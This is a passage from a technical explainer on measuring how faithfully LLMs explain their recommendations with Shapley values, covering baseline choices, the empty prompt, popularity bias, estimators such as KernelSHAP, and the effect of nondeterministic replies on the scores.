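| Parcalabescu and Frank | the LLM that explains | influence on the answer with influence on the explanation |
| Cao and colleagues | two other recommenders | features the LLM cites with their usefulness for prediction |
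| Teofili and colleagues | the LLM that explains | importance the LLM states with the effect of removal |

The first and last studies are the most similar, since both compare the reasons a model gives with what happens when its input changes. Both find substantial mismatches, so the problem is not limited to the models of 2024. But they can't show whether newer models are more or less faithful than GPT-4o, because the tasks, the form of the explanations and the scores all differ. GPT-4o's results in Silva's study and the grocery study can't be compared either, because the grocery study doesn't test what influenced GPT-4o.

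In Silva's table, comparisons down a column are safer than comparisons across a row, because all four models received the same lists. They are still imperfect, because each model explained its own recommendations, and a model that draws on more of the list has a larger number of important items to cite.

None of the four tests checks whether an explanation describes the right rule for combining the inputs. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) examined this for LLMs that recommend items to a group. The recommendations often resembled those produced by adding up the members' ratings, but the explanations typically referred to averaging them. The two rules give the same ranking if everyone has rated every item, but they can differ if ratings are missing. An explanation could therefore cite the right ratings and still be wrong about how the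 model used them.

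## How much does the result depend on what replaces a missing item?

A Shapley value compares prompts that include an item with prompts that don't, so the tester has to choose a replacement for the missing item, called the baseline. A model with a fixed set of features always needs some value there. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on fast Shapley explanations, lists three common choices: a reference value, values drawn from the whole dataset, or values drawn from cases that match the remaining features. An LLM can read a list of any length, so the tester can also leave the item out. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which compares versions of the Shapley value, warns that the choices "are not interchangeable" and that a neutral reference value rarely exists.

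### Four baselines

The table shows what the line for liked films could contain when *Thelma & Louise* is missing from the user's list.

| Baseline | Liked films in the prompt | What the Shapley value then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | *Terminator 2*; *Charlie's Angels* | what the film adds to a shorter list |
| Placeholder | *Terminator 2*; *Charlie's Angels*; unknown film | what the title adds if the model already knows that there is a third film |
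| Random catalogue item | *Terminator 2*; *Charlie's Angels*; any film | what the film adds compared with an arbitrary one |
| Other users' histories | *Terminator 2*; *Charlie's Angels*; a film that another user liked, averaged over many users | what the film adds compared with what people typically like |

In Silva's formula, the recommender runs on the coalition alone, which suggests that missing items are deleted, but Silva doesn't say how the prompt handled them. The template has one line for liked films and one for disliked films. Deletion leaves at least one of these lines blank in 15 of the 64 coalitions, and a model might treat a blank line after "Liked movies" as a sign that the user likes nothing. The song template numbers the tracks, so the tester also has to choose between renumbering the remaining tracks and leaving a gap in the numbering.

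Deleting a whole title at least leaves the other titles intact, whereas masking part of a value can turn it into a different value. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining LLM predictions from tabular data, gives the example of masking the "5" in "Age: 50", which can produce "Age: 0" and make the model react to an impossible age. *TabSHAP* therefore removes entire fields and keeps the instructions fixed.

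A placeholder keeps the list at its original length. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a special mask token and argues that this removes their meaning without giving the model artificial information. This is more plausible for models that saw such a token throughout their training than for a chatbot reading a list of films. A chatbot could also mistake a placeholder in ordinary words for a film title, since *Unknown* and *Missing* are both real films. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses different placeholders in different experiments, with a mask token in one and a token for a blank space in another.

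Replacing a missing film with a random one from the catalogue keeps every line filled with a real title, but it can produce lists that nobody would write, such as one with a film among the likes and its nearly identical sequel among the dislikes. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), a paper on Shapley values that compare pairs of cases, notes that filling gaps independently of the remaining features can create implausible inputs. Another problem is that most films in a large catalogue are obscure, so the model may have little information about the replacement. The tester also has to exclude the target item from the draw, because a model is unlikely to recommend a film already on the list.

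Replacement films drawn from other users' histories are closer to what real lists contain, since popular films come up more often. If all the replacements come from one other user, they fit together, but the prompt still mixes two people's tastes. Drawing only from users who share the remaining films makes the lists more natural but changes what the values measure. *From Abstract to Actionable* warns that this kind of matching can credit a feature that has no influence on the model, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of the ignored input x. With only 94 film users, there may also be no match.

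### The empty prompt

The six Shapley values add up to 1 if the model does not recommend the same film in reply to the prompt with no films, and to 0 if it does, as with a popular film that it recommends to anyone.

Each item's formula contains v(∅) once, in the comparison that adds the item to an empty list. That comparison has a weight of 1/6, so changing v(∅) from 0 to 1 lowers all six values by 1/6. The calculation for *The Godfather* used v(∅) = 0. The table shows what would change if Mixtral had named *The Godfather* without seeing any films.

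| Film | In Mixtral's explanation? | Value if v(∅) = 0 | Value if v(∅) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thelma & Louise* | no | 0.450 | 0.283 |
| *Scary Movie* | yes | 0.433 | 0.267 |
| *Scream* | yes | 0.383 | 0.217 |
| *Friday the 13th* | yes | 0.133 | −0.033 |
| *Charlie's Angels* | yes | −0.150 | −0.317 |
| *Terminator 2* | yes | −0.250 | −0.417 |

*Friday the 13th* is no longer important. Precision falls from 0.6 to 0.4 because only two of the five films that Mixtral cited are now important, and recall falls from 0.75 to 0.67 because the explanation now cites two of three important films. Weighted coverage falls from −0.18 to −0.49. All three scores fall because one of the 64 replies changed, while the explanation stayed the same.

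A default recommendation also changes what a positive value means. If the model recommends *The Godfather* even from an empty list, adding *Thelma & Louise* to that list can't introduce the recommendation. The positive value of *Thelma & Louise* must come from lists in which other films had pushed *The Godfather* out and adding *Thelma & Louise* brought it back. The explanation "Because you liked *Thelma & Louise*" would then be misleading, because the film mainly restored a recommendation the model makes by default.

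The change can also make a good explanation fail. Llama's explanation of *The Devil Wears Prada* had a weighted coverage of 0.77. If Llama, knowing nothing about the reader, would name that novel as a book to avoid, the score drops to 0.47, below the 0.5 needed to pass. Even the best possible ranking would score only 0.494, so no explanation could pass.

Some scores don't have this problem. Subtracting the same amount from every value leaves their order and the gaps between them unchanged, so rank correlations and the correlation between citation and Shapley value stay the same. Weighted coverage can also be made independent of v(∅) if the tester subtracts the score expected from a random ranking:

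(score − chance) / (best possible score − chance)

This gives −0.99 for Mixtral and 0.94 for Llama, whatever the value of v(∅). Dividing by the best possible score without subtracting chance would still let Mixtral's result change with v(∅), from −0.23 to −0.99.

Under deletion, the empty prompt is the same for every user, so at temperature zero one prompt per model and task should be enough to find v(∅). The reply names at most four titles, and v(∅) is 1 only for those. They could still account for many of the recommendations if the model gives the same few titles to many users.

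The tester should also read the reply. Silva's prompt asks for recommendations based on the user's preferences, and a model that receives none might ask for more information instead of naming films. A program would record 0 both for that reply and for one that names four other films, although only the second shows which films the model recommends by default.

Another option is to leave the empty prompt out of the calculation. *TabSHAP* samples only coalitions with at least one feature. For each feature, it takes the average of v over the sampled coalitions that include the feature and subtracts the average over those that don't. The scores therefore can't depend on v(∅), but they are not exact Shapley values and may not add up to v(N) − v(∅).

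### Do LLMs recommend the same popular items to everyone?

The size of this problem depends on how often the target is one of the model's default recommendations. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) argues that even an LLM not trained on recommendation data relies on popularity associations from its general training. In Silva's study, the films GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended tended to have high IMDb ratings, while the random recommendations did not. Silva takes this as evidence of popularity bias, but a rating measures how much people liked a film, not how many saw it.

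*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), a benchmark, looked at the items that LLMs chose wrongly. Items of below-average popularity made up 40.0% of one set of errors and 44.5% of another, and the paper concludes that popularity bias remains. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the available items had below-average popularity.

LLMs may still favour popular items less than conventional recommenders do. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* draws this conclusion from earlier research, but adds that training an LLM on recommendation data can make the bias worse. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) also cites evidence that the bias is weaker in LLMs and that some prompts reduce it further. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring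 Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, tested ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on films, music and books. They found that ChatGPT-4 balanced novelty and diversity at least as well as conventional recommenders, and that both versions did well on accuracy and novelty for users with short histories.

Even if a model's bias is weak on average, it may still recommend a few titles by default. The closest evidence on the empty prompt comes from *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (Andre, Dyer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 a catalogue of 500 highly rated films and asked for the best 20 for a user with no viewing history. One version of the prompt described a neutral user, and others added a single attribute such as gender or nationality. Even for the neutral user, the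 models produced full lists, mostly of Western films.

The lists for neutral users also overlapped with the others. For films, the average overlap was about 0.45 (titles in both lists divided by titles in either), or roughly 12 shared films out of 20. Two lists drawn at random from the catalogue would share fewer than one film on average. For songs, Gemma's lists shared about 17 of 20. This overlap suggests that the models have strong defaults, but the order of the catalogue may have contributed. The catalogue contained only acclaimed films, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would choose a famous film over an obscure one.

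The results make it plausible that some of the famous titles in Silva's study were defaults, but they don't show whether *The Godfather* was one of them.

### When the baseline changes the verdict

When the model has a default recommendation, switching from deletion to random substitution can change the sign of an item's value. Suppose a user likes two films, A and B, and the model recommends a popular target item. Under deletion, the model also recommends the target from the empty list and from A alone, but not from B alone. Under random substitution, the tester replaces each missing film with many different films in turn and records how often the model recommends the target. The numbers in the table are invented.

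| User's films in the prompt | v under deletion | v under random substitution |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0.1 |
| A | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

With two items, each Shapley value is the average of two comparisons. Under deletion, they are

φ(A) = ½ × [(1 − 1) + (1 − 0)] = 0.5

φ(B) = ½ × [(0 − 1) + (1 − 1)] = −0.5

Under random substitution, they are

φ(A) = ½ × [(0.7 − 0.1) + (1 − 0.1)] = 0.75

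φ(B) = ½ × [(0.1 − 0.1) + (1 − 0.7)] = 0.15

If an explanation cites both films, its precision is 1/2 under deletion, because only A is above the cutoff of 0.1. Under random substitution, both films are above the cutoff, so precision is 1. If the explanation ranks A first, its weighted coverage rises from 0.25 to 0.825, crossing 0.5.

Both calculations are correct. Deletion gives B a negative value because B on its own makes the model move away from its default. Two random films usually do this too, so under random substitution B does no more harm than any other film. It even helps when A is present, because A with B always leads to the target, while A with a random film does so only 70% of the time.

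A user who reads "because you liked B" may wonder what would happen if they removed B from their profile, and deletion answers that question. Explaining why a user received a recommendation that most people don't get requires a comparison with other people's films, which substitution provides. But if the model recommends the target to almost everyone, v(∅) is close to 1 under substitution too, so the Shapley values again sum to almost zero.

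### A missing film can become a recommendation

A film on the user's list is also one the model could recommend, so deleting it from the list makes it available as a recommendation. Most explanations of predictions don't have to deal with this problem.

For example, suppose a user liked *Toy Story*, *Toy Story 2* and *Toy Story 3*, and the model recommends *Monsters, Inc.* and *Finding Nemo*. If we remove *Toy Story 2* from the list, it becomes the obvious film to recommend. If the model then recommends it with *Monsters, Inc.*, *Finding Nemo* drops out and v falls from 1 to 0. *Toy Story 2* gets credit for *Finding Nemo* even if the model rates *Finding Nemo* as highly as before, because having *Toy Story 2* on the list kept it from taking one of the two places.

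This is a real effect of listing the film, but it isn't what "because you liked *Toy Story 2*" means. The same can happen with disliked films, since the model also has to name two films to avoid. It may be especially common for songs, where the missing track is by definition a good fit for the playlist. Placeholders and substitutes don't prevent it, because the title is still absent from the prompt.

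The tester can count how many of the stored replies recommend a missing item. If many do, one solution is to ask for eight films the user would like instead of two, remove any of the user's six films, which leaves at least two, and keep the first two that remain. The same works for films to avoid. This makes the replies longer but takes no more prompts. The tester would have to use the same procedure for the full list, because a model asked for eight films may make different choices. Telling the model not to recommend the missing films would be a mistake, because it would put their titles back into the prompt.

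Deletion also changes the length and order of the list. A model given one film has less information than a model given six and may stay closer to its defaults, so part of a film's apparent influence may come from adding any film at all. Deleting *Terminator 2* also moves *Charlie's Angels* to the start of the list. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* includes position bias among the new biases that LLMs bring to recommendation. If the model gives extra weight to the first film, the calculation would credit *Terminator 2* with the effect of moving *Charlie's Angels*.

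Replacing a missing item with a placeholder or substitute keeps the length and positions fixed, so comparing the results with those from deletion can show whether length or position matters. Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. When Di Palma and colleagues told ChatGPT what a user liked and asked for 50 recommendations, about 71% of the lists were too short or contained repeats. Asking it to act as a recommender system eliminated the repeats.

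### SPINRec: other users' profiles as baselines

Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, tested the use of real user profiles for conventional recommenders. Their method, SPINRec, represents a user as a long row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every item the user has interacted with. It builds on integrated gradients, with a path from a baseline row z to the user's row x. The attribution of item i is

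(xᵢ − zᵢ) × average gradient for item i along the path

An all-zero baseline, which corresponds to the empty prompt, gives no attribution to items the user hasn't interacted with, because xᵢ and zᵢ are both 0. But conventional recommenders also learn from missing interactions. If the baseline z is another user's profile, items that appear only in that profile can also receive attributions. SPINRec samples several profiles, computes a set of attributions from each, and keeps the set that does best on a faithfulness test.

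In such a test, Barkan and colleagues remove the items with the highest attributions step by step and check whether the target stays among the top five recommendations. The table shows how often the target stays there, averaged over the steps, so lower numbers are better. It covers three types of recommender (matrix factorization, a variational autoencoder and neural collaborative filtering) on MovieLens film data and Yahoo music data.

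| Data and recommender | SHAP | Cosine similarity | DeepSHAP | All-zero baseline | SPINRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, factorization | 0.812 | 0.646 | 0.431 | 0.418 | 0.410 |
| MovieLens, autoencoder | 0.602 | 0.412 | 0.340 | 0.236 | 0.189 |
| MovieLens, neural | 0.501 | 0.263 | 0.210 | 0.211 | 0.185 |
| Yahoo, factorization | 0.530 | 0.331 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.246 |
| Yahoo, autoencoder | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.362 | 0.320 | 0.280 |
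| Yahoo, neural | 0.561 | 0.456 | 0.253 | 0.250 | 0.238 |

SPINRec does best in all six cases. Its advantage over the all-zero baseline is small for factorization and largest for the autoencoder. In a separate check on the neural recommender, sampling more than about ten profiles brought little further improvement.

However, the comparison with the all-zero baseline doesn't isolate the benefit of realistic profiles, because SPINRec keeps the best of several attempts and the control gets only one. Averaging the attributions from all sampled profiles, which Barkan and colleagues mention as an option, would be a fairer test. The evaluation also removes items by setting them to zero, so it measures how well each method predicts the effects of deletion, even if the method uses other baselines.

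The SHAP control has the worst result of all ten methods in every row, worse even than cosine similarity, which only ranks the user's items by how similar they are to the target. This shows that a method isn't reliable merely because it is based on Shapley values. It is not strong evidence against the exact Shapley values in Silva's study, because the control approximates Shapley values with ten clusters, and DeepSHAP, a different approximation, does much better.

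SPINRec requires gradients, so it can't be applied to GPT-4o, but a tester could still borrow its idea of filling gaps with items from other users' lists. Sampling ten users for every incomplete list would raise the number of prompts per user from 64 to 631. The benefit may be smaller than for the autoencoder, because a prompt with six films gives an LLM little information about the thousands of films it leaves out.

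Choosing the baseline after seeing the LLM's explanations would also be risky, because a tester could make almost any explanation look more faithful by picking the baseline whose Shapley values agree with it best. Testers should therefore choose the baseline before making the comparison.

### Replacements have effects of their own

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines baselines for text with BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to classify sentences. In one example, BERT classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure the influence of "plot", the tester has to replace it. The paper compares random replacements, which come from other texts, with conditional replacements, which a language model suggests to fit the rest of the sentence.

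A replacement word that fits the sentence can still distort the result. In one comparison, BERT gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" 0.51. "Plot" therefore seems to make the review much less negative, although Lu's reference ranking puts it second among the words that made the original review negative. "Practice" pushed BERT further toward negative than "plot" did. Similarly, if a tester replaces *Thelma & Louise* with a gangster film that makes *The Godfather* an even more obvious choice, *Thelma & Louise* will seem to have counted against *The Godfather*.

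Lu addresses this by giving more weight to replacement words that BERT classifies with low confidence on their own. On BERT, this improved both random and conditional baselines across five classification datasets, judged by how the output changed when important words were replaced with padding. Without the weights, random replacements did better than conditional ones on three datasets, so a more natural sentence was not reliably a better baseline.

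The weighting causes a problem that Lu doesn't discuss. The formula multiplies the output after replacement by a weight of at most 1 and doesn't correct for the reduction. If the output is 0.8 both with a word and with its replacement, and the weight is 0.5, the word gets 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, even though replacing it didn't change the output. The result therefore no longer has the null player property.

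Lu also asked GPT-4 to rank the words by their importance to BERT's classification. Comparing these rankings with the Shapley values comes close to scoring an LLM's explanation against different baselines. The table shows the average rank correlation between the two for film reviews and for voice assistant requests.

| Baseline | Film reviews | Voice requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.086 | 0.175 |
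| Conditional | 0.071 | 0.213 |
| Random, weighted | 0.231 | 0.160 |
| Conditional, weighted | 0.161 | 0.140 |

GPT-4's rankings are the same in every row, but on film reviews their agreement with the Shapley values more than triples from the lowest result to the highest. The weights that increase agreement on film reviews reduce it on voice requests. A tester could therefore report quite different levels of agreement for identical explanations. All the correlations are weak, and they don't measure how well GPT-4 explains its own output, because it was explaining another model's.

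### What a study should report

A study should print at least one prompt with missing items to show what happens to blank lines, separators and numbering. It should also print the reply to the empty prompt, and report v(∅) for each target item and whether that value was measured or set to 0.

Deletion is the most sensible main baseline for explanations addressed to users, because users can remove items from their profiles. The study should repeat part of the test with another baseline and report how many explanations switch between passing and failing. A placeholder needs the fewest new prompts, at most 63 per user, because the full prompt stays the same. Twenty film users would need at most 1,260 per model, about a fifth of the original number. Substituting items from other users' lists takes far more prompts, but it also shows whether an explanation identifies what distinguishes this user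 from others.

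## How much does the result depend on approximation and on chance?

Exact Shapley values require 64 prompts for six input items but 1,048,576 for 20, which would take 12 days per user at one prompt per second. For longer lists the tester has to estimate the values from a sample of coalitions or combine items into groups. Even the exact calculation contains some error, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

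### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling applies the definition of the Shapley value to a random selection of orders. With 20 films, it works as follows:

1. Put the films in a random order.
2. Start with the empty list, add the films one at a time in that order, and send a prompt after each addition.
3. Record how much v changes when each film arrives.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the changes for each film.

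All orders share the empty list and the full list, so each order needs 19 new prompts. A hundred orders need about 1,900, or roughly 1,700 if the tester reuses replies to repeated lists.

Suppose a film's true value is 0.1 and adding it always changes v by 0 or 1. The film then brings in the target item in 10% of all orders, and its effect in a random order has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The standard error of the estimate is 0.3 divided by the square root of the number of orders, which is 0.08 for 13 orders (about 250 prompts) and 0.03 for 100 orders. A standard error of 0.01 would require 900 orders, or about 17,000 prompts.

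This matters for Silva's cutoff of 0.1. The table shows how often a film would pass.

| True value | Passes with 13 orders | Passes with 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 38% | 42% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 77% | 99% |

With 13 sampled orders, a film whose true value is twice the cutoff of 0.1 gets an estimate below the cutoff almost a quarter of the time, which lowers the precision score of an explanation that correctly cites it. A hundred orders are enough for that film, but no realistic number can reliably show whether a film very close to the cutoff is above or below it. Estimates vary more than the table indicates for films that sometimes push the target out of the recommendations.

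*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of robot control, checked permutation sampling on small artificial games whose exact values were available. With 128 orders, the average error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the true ranking was above 0.89 in all three types of game.

### KernelSHAP's weighted regression

Permutation sampling uses each reply only for the films that arrive just before and just after it. KernelSHAP, the most widely used estimator, uses every reply for all the films at once. It gives each film i a number x(i) and tries to predict v(S) by adding up the numbers of the films in S. It chooses the numbers that minimize

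Σ k(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ x(i)]²

where the inner sum runs over the films in S, and all the x(i) together must add up to v(N) − v(∅). The weight k(S) for a coalition of s films out of n is

k(S) = 1 / [number of coalitions of size s × s × (n − s)]

If the outer sum includes every coalition except the empty and full lists, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

The best fit gives the Shapley values even when its predictions are poor. In the earlier example, where either film A or film B is enough and C has no effect, all six coalitions have the same weight, 1/6. The best fit is 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 0 for C, which are the Shapley values. But it predicts 1/2 for A alone, B alone, A with C and B with C, while the true result is 1 in all four cases.

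To use fewer prompts, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to k(S) and fits the Shapley values to that sample. With 20 films, it draws one-film lists about five times as often as ten-film lists.

Practical versions also draw coalitions in pairs, so whenever the sample includes S, it also includes the list of all the films that S leaves out. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. Shapley values depend only on the difference between v(S) and v of the opposite list, so raising both by the same amount changes no film's Shapley value. Pairing removes the part of v that the two lists share, which would otherwise add error. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that with pairing, KernelSHAP gives the same estimates as a more complicated regression that also fits an interaction for every two films. This is useful for recommendations,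 where one film can often substitute for another.

### Estimators with guarantees

For years, no one had proved how accurate KernelSHAP was with a limited number of samples. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, a variant that samples every list size with equal probability, and proved an accuracy guarantee for it. The number of evaluations it needs grows only about as fast as n log n, instead of 2ⁿ. On eight tabular datasets, its error was on average half that of the optimized KernelSHAP in the standard software library. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) later proved guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

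A tester can't use these results to work out how many prompts one user's list needs. The bound on the error in the Shapley values depends on a quantity γ, which measures the part of v that the weighted sum doesn't fit, relative to the part it does. Musco and Witter measured γ on four datasets and found it below 1 in at least three quarters of cases. For "A or B is enough", γ is 3, so the guarantee is weaker when films are interchangeable. If all the films have equal values, the bound doesn't apply.

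Newer estimators train a small auxiliary model to predict v. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) then corrects that model's errors with the sampled results, and its guarantee depends on how accurate the predictions are. Fumagalli and colleagues use an auxiliary model to find which interactions to include in the regression. They compared 11 estimators on eight tasks, with about 100 evaluations per player. The table shows the results for DistilBERT, a small language model, with 14 players and 1,440 of the 16,384 possible coalitions.

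| Estimator | Mean squared error, DistilBERT | Average rank over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00008 | 3.25 |
| Regression-adjusted | 0.00003 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP (Fumagalli and colleagues) | 0.00005 | 1.50 |

A tester with 20 films should therefore use a regression method with paired samples instead of permutation sampling, though none of the benchmark's eight tasks involves an LLM recommending films. The benchmark also uses a larger sampling budget than CC-SHAP, which samples only about two coalitions per token.

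*MaxShapley* (2025), which credits the sources behind an LLM's answer, avoids most of the computation in another way. An LLM splits the finished answer into key points and judges how well each source supports each point. The method then calculates Shapley values from those judgments, without generating more answers from subsets of the sources. On one dataset, KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens for similar accuracy. But this shortcut would be unsuitable for testing explanations, because it measures which films seem to support the recommendation, not which films changed it.

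### Grouping items

Grouping a user's profile into clusters avoids sampling coalitions by reducing the number of players. *Why This, Not That?* uses ten clusters per user, and each cluster is either entirely present or entirely absent, so 1,024 coalitions are enough however long the profile is.

A cluster's value doesn't show which of its films mattered. If three horror films have a joint value of 0.6, each may be worth 0.2, or one may account for the full 0.6. An explanation that cites *Scream* could then be right or wrong. Positive and negative effects can also cancel within a cluster. In the *Godfather* example, the three liked films have values of 0.450, −0.150 and −0.250, which add up to 0.05. A cluster value near that sum would make the liked films look unimportant.

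However, the value of a cluster isn't necessarily the sum of its members' values, because grouping creates a different game. If any one of three films is enough for the recommendation, each is worth 1/3. If the tester puts two of them in one cluster, the cluster and the remaining film are worth 1/2 each, so the remaining film's value rises even though nothing about it has changed.

SHAP with clusters did badly in *Why This, Not That?*, which tested two conventional recommenders. The test removed the items each method scored highest until a lower-ranked recommendation overtook the top one. On MovieLens with matrix factorization, this worked for 32% of users with SHAP, 80% with the best method, and 56% when the most popular items were removed first. SHAP had the lowest success rate, or tied for it, in all six combinations of dataset and recommender. The experiment doesn't show how much of this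 is due to the clusters, because it didn't test SHAP without them.

Grouping is more suitable when the explanation refers to groups, as in "because you like horror films", and the clusters match groups a reader would recognize. If the explanation names single films, the tester can split the most influential clusters and leave the rest grouped. With 20 films in ten pairs, splitting two pairs gives 12 players and 4,096 coalitions, and the tester already has the replies for 1,024 of them. The other 16 films still have no values of their own.

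### Every reply is a single draw

With six films, the tester can send all 64 prompts and needs neither sampling nor groups. But each v(S) still comes from only one reply. Suppose the model would name *The Godfather* in 90% of its replies to a partial list. The tester will usually record 1 and occasionally 0, so the recorded value has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The effect on a Shapley value follows from the weights in the formula. Expressed in sixtieths, the squares of the weights of a film's 32 comparisons add up to

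2 × 10² + 10 × 2² + 20 × 1² = 260

Each comparison involves two replies, one with the film and one without, which doubles the total to 520. The full list doesn't contribute, because v(N) is fixed at 1. Its weight is 10, so the total falls to 420. If every other reply has a variance of 0.09 and the replies are independent, then

variance of the Shapley value = 0.09 × 420/60² = 0.0105

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.10, which is as large as the cutoff. An approximate 95% interval extends 0.20 on either side of the estimate. *Friday the 13th*, with an estimated value of 0.133, could lie between −0.07 and 0.33, so the test can't establish whether it was important. *Thelma & Louise*, at 0.450, would still be well above the cutoff.

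The difference between two films' values has a standard deviation of 0.14 under the same assumptions. The values of *Thelma & Louise*, *Scary Movie* and *Scream* differ by at most 0.07, so their order is uncertain. Weighted coverage has a standard deviation of 0.13 when the explanation and its ranking stay the same, so an explanation that scores 0.6 in one run could easily fall below the 0.5 mark in a second.

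The 10% chance of the rarer outcome is an assumption. If the chance were 1%, the standard deviation of a film's value would be 0.03. Averages over many users also vary much less than individual results. Over 94 users with independent errors, the 0.13 for weighted coverage falls to about 0.013 for the mean.

Musco and Witter tested the effect of noise by adding random numbers to v(S). On a dataset with four inputs, where the estimators could use every coalition, all of the error came from the noise. On larger datasets, Leverage SHAP lost most of its advantage over optimized KernelSHAP when the noise was very strong.

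### Which properties survive random replies?

Naudot and colleagues examined which of the Shapley properties still hold when an LLM's replies vary. They compared four methods:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new reply for every use of a coalition | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley values, one stored reply per coalition | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
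| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

The "yes" for the null player property means only that a film gets 0 if adding it never changes a recorded result. Even with stored replies, a film that has no effect on the model's probabilities can get a nonzero value, because the replies with and without it may differ by chance.

Storing and reusing replies doesn't make a single film's value less precise, since each coalition appears only once in that film's formula. The 384 prompts that six films require without storage would be enough for six replies per coalition, and averaging these would lower the standard deviation in the example from 0.10 to 0.04. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging several replies does not restore efficiency if the tester draws new replies for each use. Efficiency does hold if the tester stores the average and reuses it.

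The sliding window is a compromise between leave-one-out and the full calculation. It takes a few neighbouring items, such as the first three, and computes their Shapley values while everything else stays in the prompt. The window then moves by one item, and each item's final score is its average Shapley value over the windows that contain it. For 20 films and a window of three, this takes only 76 different prompts.

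However, the scores depend on the order of the films in the list. Suppose either film A or film B alone is enough for the recommendation. If they are the first two of the 20 films, A gets 1/2 and B gets 1/4, although they are interchangeable. If they are at opposite ends, no window removes both, so both get 0, as they would under leave-one-out.

Naudot and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy by having GPT-4.1 mini suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. They compared each method's values with Shapley values computed from new replies. As the number of symptoms changed, agreement was most stable for Shapley values computed from stored replies. It fluctuated considerably for leave-one-out, and a window of three was in between. From four to ten symptoms, the running time of both full Shapley calculations grew exponentially, while that of the other two methods grew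 roughly linearly. Smaller windows were faster without being proportionally less accurate.

This comparison has two limitations for testing explanations. The reference values were one outcome of a random process, so even a perfect method would not have matched them exactly. The comparison also measured agreement by cosine similarity, which can stay high even when a film crosses the cutoff.

### Does temperature zero make replies repeatable?

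LLMs often give different replies to identical prompts at temperature zero, even though they always pick the most probable next token at that setting. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also warns in its documentation that results at this setting are not fully deterministic.

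Computers round numbers during the model's calculations, and the rounding can depend on how the server groups prompts from different users. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes how such tiny differences can change one token and then the rest of the text. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies using software whose results don't depend on the grouping. According to *GYROval*, such settings reduce the number of tokens a server can process by about a third, and commercial interfaces don't currently guarantee repeatable replies.

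Eighty different texts do not necessarily contain 80 different recommendations. Silva's recommendation prompt asks for only four titles, which leaves less room for differences than a long text, and v(S) changes only if the target appears in the list or disappears from it. Close decisions are the most likely to change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of hardware and found that they hardly varied near 0 or 1 but varied considerably between 0.2 and 0.8.

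Temperature zero can also exaggerate small differences between prompts. If there are only two possible titles and *The Godfather* has a probability of 51% with one list and 49% with another, temperature zero changes these probabilities to 100% and 0%. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may only move the variation elsewhere or introduce bias. In a true/false example, lowering the temperature from one to zero tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4, and shifted its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4.

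Users can't set the temperature of some newer models, including GPT-5, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task three times. The overall success rate was always close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements. Similarly, a model's average score could be stable while the verdicts on individual explanations change.

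### A procedure for measuring the uncertainty

The tester should first repeat the full prompt, for example 20 times, and report how often the target item appears. If it appears in only 12 of the 20 replies, the recommendation depended partly on chance, which no list of influential films can explain, and v(N) should be 0.6 instead of 1.

The next step is to repeat the other prompts under the same settings and average the results for each coalition. Because Shapley values are linear, the Shapley values of these averages equal the average of the Shapley values from the separate runs. Five complete runs take 320 prompts per user, or 6,400 prompts per model for 20 film users, which is slightly more than one run for all 94 users.

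A tester who can send fewer prompts should repeat the coalitions with the largest weights most often. In the example with a variance of 0.09, the tester could send the empty prompt ten times, each list of one or five films four times, and every other partial list once. These 108 prompts lower the standard deviation of each film's value from 0.10 to 0.06. For long lists, testing new coalitions is better than repeating old ones, because it reduces both the sampling error and the error from random variation in the replies.

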